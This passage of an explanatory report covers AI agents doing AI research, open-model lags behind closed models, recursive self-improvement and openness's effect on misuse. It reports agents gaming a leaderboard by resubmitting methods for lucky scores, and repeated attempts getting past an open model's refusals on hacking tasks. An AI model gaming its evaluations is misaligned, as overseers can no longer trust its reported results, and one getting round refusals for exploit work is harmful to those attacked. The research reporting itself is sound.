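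The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had trouble testing them.

In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. In the detector project, it tried six approaches and, within 14 hours, had dropped them all after small tests, mostly on data it had artificially altered. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

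People who design reinforcement learning algorithms face the same difficulty. An agent that gave up on ideas this quickly would probably have discarded the robot-arm program that worked with only one of its three seeds.

The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

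Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a different model and software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent program Codex, but the results were little better. The agent did improve on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset that had changed naturally, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made no novel contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the verdicts were not close, and the researchers have published the reviews for others to check. The study is good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not reliably do this kind of research on its own. It can't show how a stronger model would do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude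 Opus 5.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The same Opus 4.8 did far better when the research question came with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model. The agent then posted the result where the other four could see it and started on its next proposal.

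The score measures how far the method closes the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior on three to five benchmarks. It combines the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40%. The program also disqualifies any method that makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

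For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

However, the people couldn't test their ideas, while the agents could test theirs about 150 times. On three of the seven problems, no human idea got a valid score above zero. Anyone who saw a zero would have looked for the benchmark that caused it, and a small change might have been enough to fix the problem.

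Picking the best of 150 scores also favors lucky measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the best would appear roughly 8 points better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller because the methods differed in quality. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between agents and people. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid the researchers.

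The improvement over the untrained models is better supported, because on all ten problems the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Agents mostly adapted known methods to each problem. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model that rated novelty out of 100 scored the human ideas slightly lower than the agents' winning methods, at 36 versus 39 on sycophancy and 41 versus 42 on power seeking.

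Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets of runs reached similar scores. As in the automated searches for reinforcement learning rules, proposing candidates did not limit progress.

Like human researchers, agents can rerun a method until a lucky seed gives a misleadingly good score, and they can do this for hours without a break. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

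The researchers also ran a more ambitious test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit that covered only the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. To keep the test quick, the researchers let the agent change only the training data, so it was designing a dataset rather than an algorithm.

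An Anthropic study from April 2026 seems to fit the same pattern. The task was to recover as much as possible of the performance a strong model loses when it learns from a weaker model's supervision. According to the website Gaugr, two researchers recovered 23% in about a week, while AI agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had again chosen the problem and how to score it.

### When a good score misleads

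A score is useful only if it measures what the researchers care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Everyone would then be too confident in the results.

Algorithm design is easier to supervise than some alignment research, since a trained agent's return can be measured. But an AI agent that searches for higher scores could easily credit a real improvement to the wrong cause, as happened in the papers on action-dependent baselines.

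Chen and colleagues had a partial safeguard. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Many papers written by people would fail that check, including the original PPO paper. But an accurate description doesn't show which part of a method produced the gain. Finding that out requires removing the parts one at a time, as Engstrom and colleagues did with PPO.

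### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI can observe agents doing real research on models that outsiders never see. But both companies report their own figures and benefit if people believe their agents are capable.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

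The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, which means Anthropic's own model was rating its own contribution.

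The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. Even if Claude takes over a task gradually, the task doesn't count toward the figure until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. The figure is also weak evidence about algorithm design in particular, since research and development includes much routine engineering.

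OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It also includes time agents spend on dead ends.

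OpenAI's breakdown of the text its agents produce is more informative. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. Since then, technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably, while high-level planning remains a minimal share. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so planning would be a small share even if agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

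Agents still need help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks the agents failed.

Agents also seem to be replacing some of the informal help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An agent with access to a company's code and records can apparently supply some of the tacit knowledge that papers leave out, though only to people inside the company.

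Some of the boldest claims are hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but that its 81-page report on the model doesn't mention this. According to gentic.news, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

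### Does the gap widen or close?

Agents have made reinforcement learning algorithms much easier to implement. They can write the core of PPO or GRPO, set up the machines and run the experiments. Matching a published result from the paper alone is harder, and there is less evidence on how well current models do it. But an agent that can keep investigating a wrong score overnight should shorten the search for bugs, which took people like Rahtz weeks.

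Whether agents can design algorithms depends largely on whether someone has already reduced the problem to a number that a short experiment can measure. If so, agents can both propose and test ideas, which narrows the gap between designing and implementing. One example is the search for a better variant of PPO on simulated robots, which computers could do even before language models were used. Agents have so far done badly when the researcher has to decide what is worth measuring, or whether a failed test should end a project. In those cases the gap widens, because coding gets easier and the rest of the work doesn't.

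GRPO would have involved both kinds of work. An agent told to reduce the memory needed to train language models with PPO could plausibly have suggested removing the value network and using a group average instead. But somebody first had to notice that memory was a problem worth solving.

Humans may not stay better than AI at choosing what to do next for long. Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the next step its models chose with the one the human had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is again a company's measurement of its own models, and choosing one good step is easier than directing a project for six days. Still, the result is some evidence that the weakness Kirgis and colleagues found is shrinking.

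The cost of experiments is a harder limit to overcome. Agents beat the 28 researchers largely by trying more things, and 150 attempts at half an hour each need only 75 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that show up only in long runs. Designing an algorithm for training large reasoning models is one such problem, because the recipe that looks best early in a run can be the wrong one. At the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 150 attempts would take about 15 million GPU-hours and cost about $30 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. At that price, an agent would have to choose its experiments about as carefully as a person does.

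## What does fast spread imply for the pace of capability progress?

Other groups can now copy a published method within weeks, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the best systems improve any faster. Fast spread has three effects, and not all of them speed up progress. Followers catch up with the leaders sooner, and teams can build on each other's ideas as well as their own. But inventors gain less from a new method, because their rivals soon have it too.

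### Two invented examples

Suppose the best model's score on some index rises by 14 points a year, and followers reach each score four months later. The followers are then about 5 points behind (14 × 4/12). If the lag falls to two months, the gap shrinks to a little over 2 points, which benefits the followers and their customers, but the best score still rises by 14 points a year.

Teams that build on each other's ideas can speed up the frontier itself. Suppose two teams each find three improvements a year, and each improvement makes training 1.2 times as efficient. A team that uses only its own three becomes 1.2³ = 1.73 times as efficient in a year. If all six improvements are distinct and compatible, and the teams share them, both become 1.2⁶ = 2.99 times as efficient. Other assumptions give other results:

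| What the two teams do | Improvements each can use | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their three improvements secret | 3 | 1.73× |
| Share, but both found the same three | 3 | 1.73× |
| Share, with one found by both | 5 | 2.49× |
| Share six distinct improvements | 6 | 2.99× |
| Share, but each now finds only two | 4 | 2.07× |
| Share, but each now finds only one | 2 | 1.44× |

Different teams' work probably often overlaps, because teams that read the same papers run into the same problems. In early 2025, for example, both *DAPO* and Zichen Liu's group changed how GRPO averages over tokens.

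Distinct improvements may also combine to give less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several improvements to language-model training separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination gave only 7.9-fold, about two thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. If the same were true in the invented example, six improvements would give about 2.1× and three about 1.4×, so sharing would still help, but by less.

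*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an improvement affects only part of the work, the rest becomes the bottleneck. If generating answers and training on them each take half the computing, a tenfold improvement in generation makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement in generation could make it more than twice as efficient.

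The last two rows of the table show how weaker rewards for inventing could cancel the benefit of sharing. Sharing leaves both teams better off as long as each still finds more than half as many improvements as before. It is unclear how close real companies are to that threshold, but leading laboratories publish less than they used to, so they evidently think a lead is worth protecting.

A company with a better model can also earn more from sales and buy more chips to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models of AI progress, but they note that investors, not customers, currently fund most of AI laboratories' spending. Quick copying would therefore slow the leaders mainly if it discouraged investors. It could also speed them up, since a company whose lead lasts only four months has to keep inventing to stay ahead.

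### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually estimate real lags by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

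Edwards and Emberson's test is lenient toward open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When they required its score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

They also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. This is more than the 5 points in the invented example, although the frontier was rising at a similar pace, about 13 points a year between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4 in April 2026). The generous test seems to explain most of the difference, since a six-month lag at 14 points a year would be a gap of 7 points.

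The frontier also moves in jumps. On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. GPT-5.4 Pro, already on sale, was about 6 points ahead. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost 8 points.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger than their estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so closed models may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

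In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking, where a short lag matters more than in most fields. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulated networks.

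An Epoch AI test of visual reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, gives a similar lag, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

| Test | Open models from | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, earlier estimate | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
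| AISI cyber tests, earlier | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI short cyber tasks | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| AISI simulated network | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | almost 7 months |
| IKEA furniture photographs | 2026 | about 7 months |

The lag has grown slightly on the ECI and shrunk on AISI's cyber tests, so there is no clear trend. The smaller lag on cyber tests may not last. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

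### What goes into a lag

None of these figures measures how long it takes to copy an algorithm, because a company can also catch up by buying more chips, gathering better data, or training its model on a rival's answers. Training on a rival's answers can help more than the algorithm does. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model did far better on AIME after training on R1's answers than after reinforcement learning alone.

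The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If closed models refuse most requests to write exploits, a model distilled from them would have plenty of mathematics to learn from but few exploits. This is plausible, but the test scores alone can't confirm it.

The measured lag between a leader and a follower can be too long or too short. A follower may understand a method on the day of publication but wait months for chips, which makes the lag longer than the copying took. Or the leader may finish a model months before releasing it, so the follower appears closer than it is. Comparing open and closed models also misses much of the spread, because it leaves out closed companies that copy methods from other closed companies.

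### Why the same method yields less with fewer chips

A follower with the same algorithm as the leader can still stay behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, even for the group with the largest budget. The paper adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

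Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Both use every new algorithm at once, so copying takes no time. Some new capability needs 100 units of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 10 |
| After one year | 300 | 30 |
| After two years | 900 | 90 |
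| After 25 months | 1,000 | 100 |

The follower gets the capability 25 months after the leader, even if copying is instant. By then the leader has ten times as much effective compute as the capability needs, and may have found other capabilities that the follower can't yet reach.

In practice the leader's budget grows as well. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million in 2023. A follower whose spending stayed flat would have fallen further behind even as its own models improved.

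The leader's advantage disappears where extra performance has no use. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings a useful improvement, and everyone else can catch up. A follower also avoids the compute limit if the leader releases trained weights.

Small budgets may be an even greater handicap than this example implies, because some algorithms help more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with two designs, the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by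 a factor of about 350.

They then added up the other known improvements between 2012 and 2023. Algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient for someone training at the scale of the 2023 frontier, but only around 20 times as efficient for someone using about a millionth as much compute, even though both could have read the same papers. The 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over ten years.

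The large factors depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while frontier models in 2023 had many billions, so a small error in the slope would lead to a very large error at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale.

However, an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, found almost no sign that newer algorithms gained more from extra compute, and so left this effect out of its main estimate. It fitted statistical models to published results from language models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but they can't establish how large it is at untested scales. Cunningham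 and colleagues go too far in calling the finding conclusive.

They give a useful extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. A follower with compute of 10 and an algorithm of quality 10 has a capability of 100. Copying an algorithm of quality 100 leaves the follower at 100, while a leader with the same algorithm and compute of 100 reaches 10,000. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave this way, but the case shows how someone could copy a method perfectly and gain nothing from it.

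Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that algorithms may work better at large scale because researchers have been designing them for ever larger budgets. People with few chips have reason to look for different improvements, as Wu did with KataGo.

All of this evidence on scale concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, so their study gives no grounds for applying its factors to GRPO.

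### Is catching up getting cheaper faster than that?

In the example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute was 25 months behind, but measured lags are four to seven months. One possible explanation is that efficiency improves much faster than threefold a year for groups that are catching up.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with the least training compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of about 3 per year, using pretraining data from 2012 to 2023.

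The choice between these figures makes a large difference to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 10× | 12 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

Only the fastest rate implies lags close to the measured ones, which is some evidence for it. But a follower would also catch up this quickly if it trained on the answers of a leader's model or tuned its own model to the benchmarks. In the MIRI estimate, both would count as algorithmic progress.

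The estimates also depend heavily on which models a researcher compares. According to Epoch AI's list of ECI scores and training compute estimates, DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and scored higher 21 months later, which implies a rate of nearly 3× a year or somewhat more. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and came within two points of its score in less than six months, which would imply about 170× a year. That rate is not credible, because Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and converting a change over such a short interval to a yearly rate magnifies any error.

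Other estimates are mostly lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, collects three that imply roughly 3× to 4× a year. In a 2026 article, Epoch AI puts the gain at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing some assumptions could alter an estimate almost tenfold. Epoch AI adds that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

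The MIRI estimate and the lower ones partly measure different things. Matching a known capability is easier than reaching a new one, especially if the follower can study a model that has it. MIRI also counts improvements in the training that follows pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Those models reach higher scores partly by writing much more text for each answer, so some of the saving in training compute is offset by extra compute each time someone uses the model. A rate of 16× or more could therefore be about right for catching up, even if the frontier moves much more slowly.

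### Would one project's lead last?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI able to improve its own design might go through many rounds of improvement before outsiders could copy any of them. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in many organizations, which would copy from and trade with one another as firms in other industries do. He thought a project that kept to itself would miss most of these innovations and fall behind. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

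Distillation has since weakened that doubt, because it works even between language models with different designs. But outsiders can distill a better model only if its owner lets them see the model's answers, and OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought hidden.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires self-improvement to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define this as a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

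return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last number at 6.5, because making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. So one extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

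They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, which implies that each point multiplied productivity by about 1.09. The staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high.

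The 9% is an average, and the latest points may matter more than the early ones. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But when METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that AI research had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026.

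The model doesn't include copying between firms, so it can't settle whether copying would erode a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and a rival copies each improvement four months later. The leader is then always 1.44 times as efficient as the rival. If the leader speeds up to 30× a year and copying still takes four months, its advantage grows to 3.1 times. To keep the advantage at 1.44 times, the rival would have to copy each improvement in less than six weeks.

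A leader that improves quickly can widen its lead even if everything leaks, unless copying speeds up as much as inventing does. AI agents should speed up both, since they already write code and find bugs for followers and leaders. But they can't make a rival's chips arrive sooner, and a leader that was improving very quickly might stop selling access to its best model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could then become a large gap in power between companies or countries.

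The record so far mostly supports Hanson. Capabilities have spread between companies within months, as from o1 to R1. Yet the most capable models have generally stayed closed, as the compute argument would predict, so a company can stay ahead even as it loses each particular advantage. Most of this record comes from years when AI contributed little to AI research, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the figure of 9% rose past 15%.

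### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Fast spread also gives new capabilities to people who want to misuse them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps such people more than it helps defenders. Computer security researchers traditionally disclose software flaws, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. Disclosure often favors defenders, because one patch can protect millions of users at little cost.

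Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume that publishing their work will help defenders more than attackers. That depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, whether a good defense exists, and how easily that defense can reach everyone who needs it. For example, a method for generating convincing fake messages exploits human trust, which a software patch can't fix.

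*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) responded to growing concern about open models by arguing that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. It found that most studies of misuse had not done so. Marginal risk is worth measuring, but it changes as models improve, so a reassuring result for a 2023 model is little evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

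Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' head start gives defenders an advantage. If the leaders' models can find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, the leaders can help others fix those flaws in time. This depends on the field, since in biology a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped design.

Organizations can run open models on their own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt them to their needs, and use them for some kinds of safety research that require the weights. But once the weights are released, the developer can't monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. The safeguards on the models AISI tested did little to hinder its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost an estimated $46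 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models.

These dangers come mainly from releasing trained weights. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 has the finished capability, while someone who reads the GRPO paper still needs a strong base model, suitable data and a lot of compute. Published methods also add some risk, because people can use them to train new skills into weights they already have. But the benefit of combining ideas comes largely from published methods, so a laboratory that published most of its methods and withheld its most dangerous weights would slow the field's progress relatively little.

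Holding back weights only delays the spread of capabilities, and how much the delay helps depends on who is defending. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A software company that releases updates every week can fix many flaws in four months, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old machines can't do much in that time.
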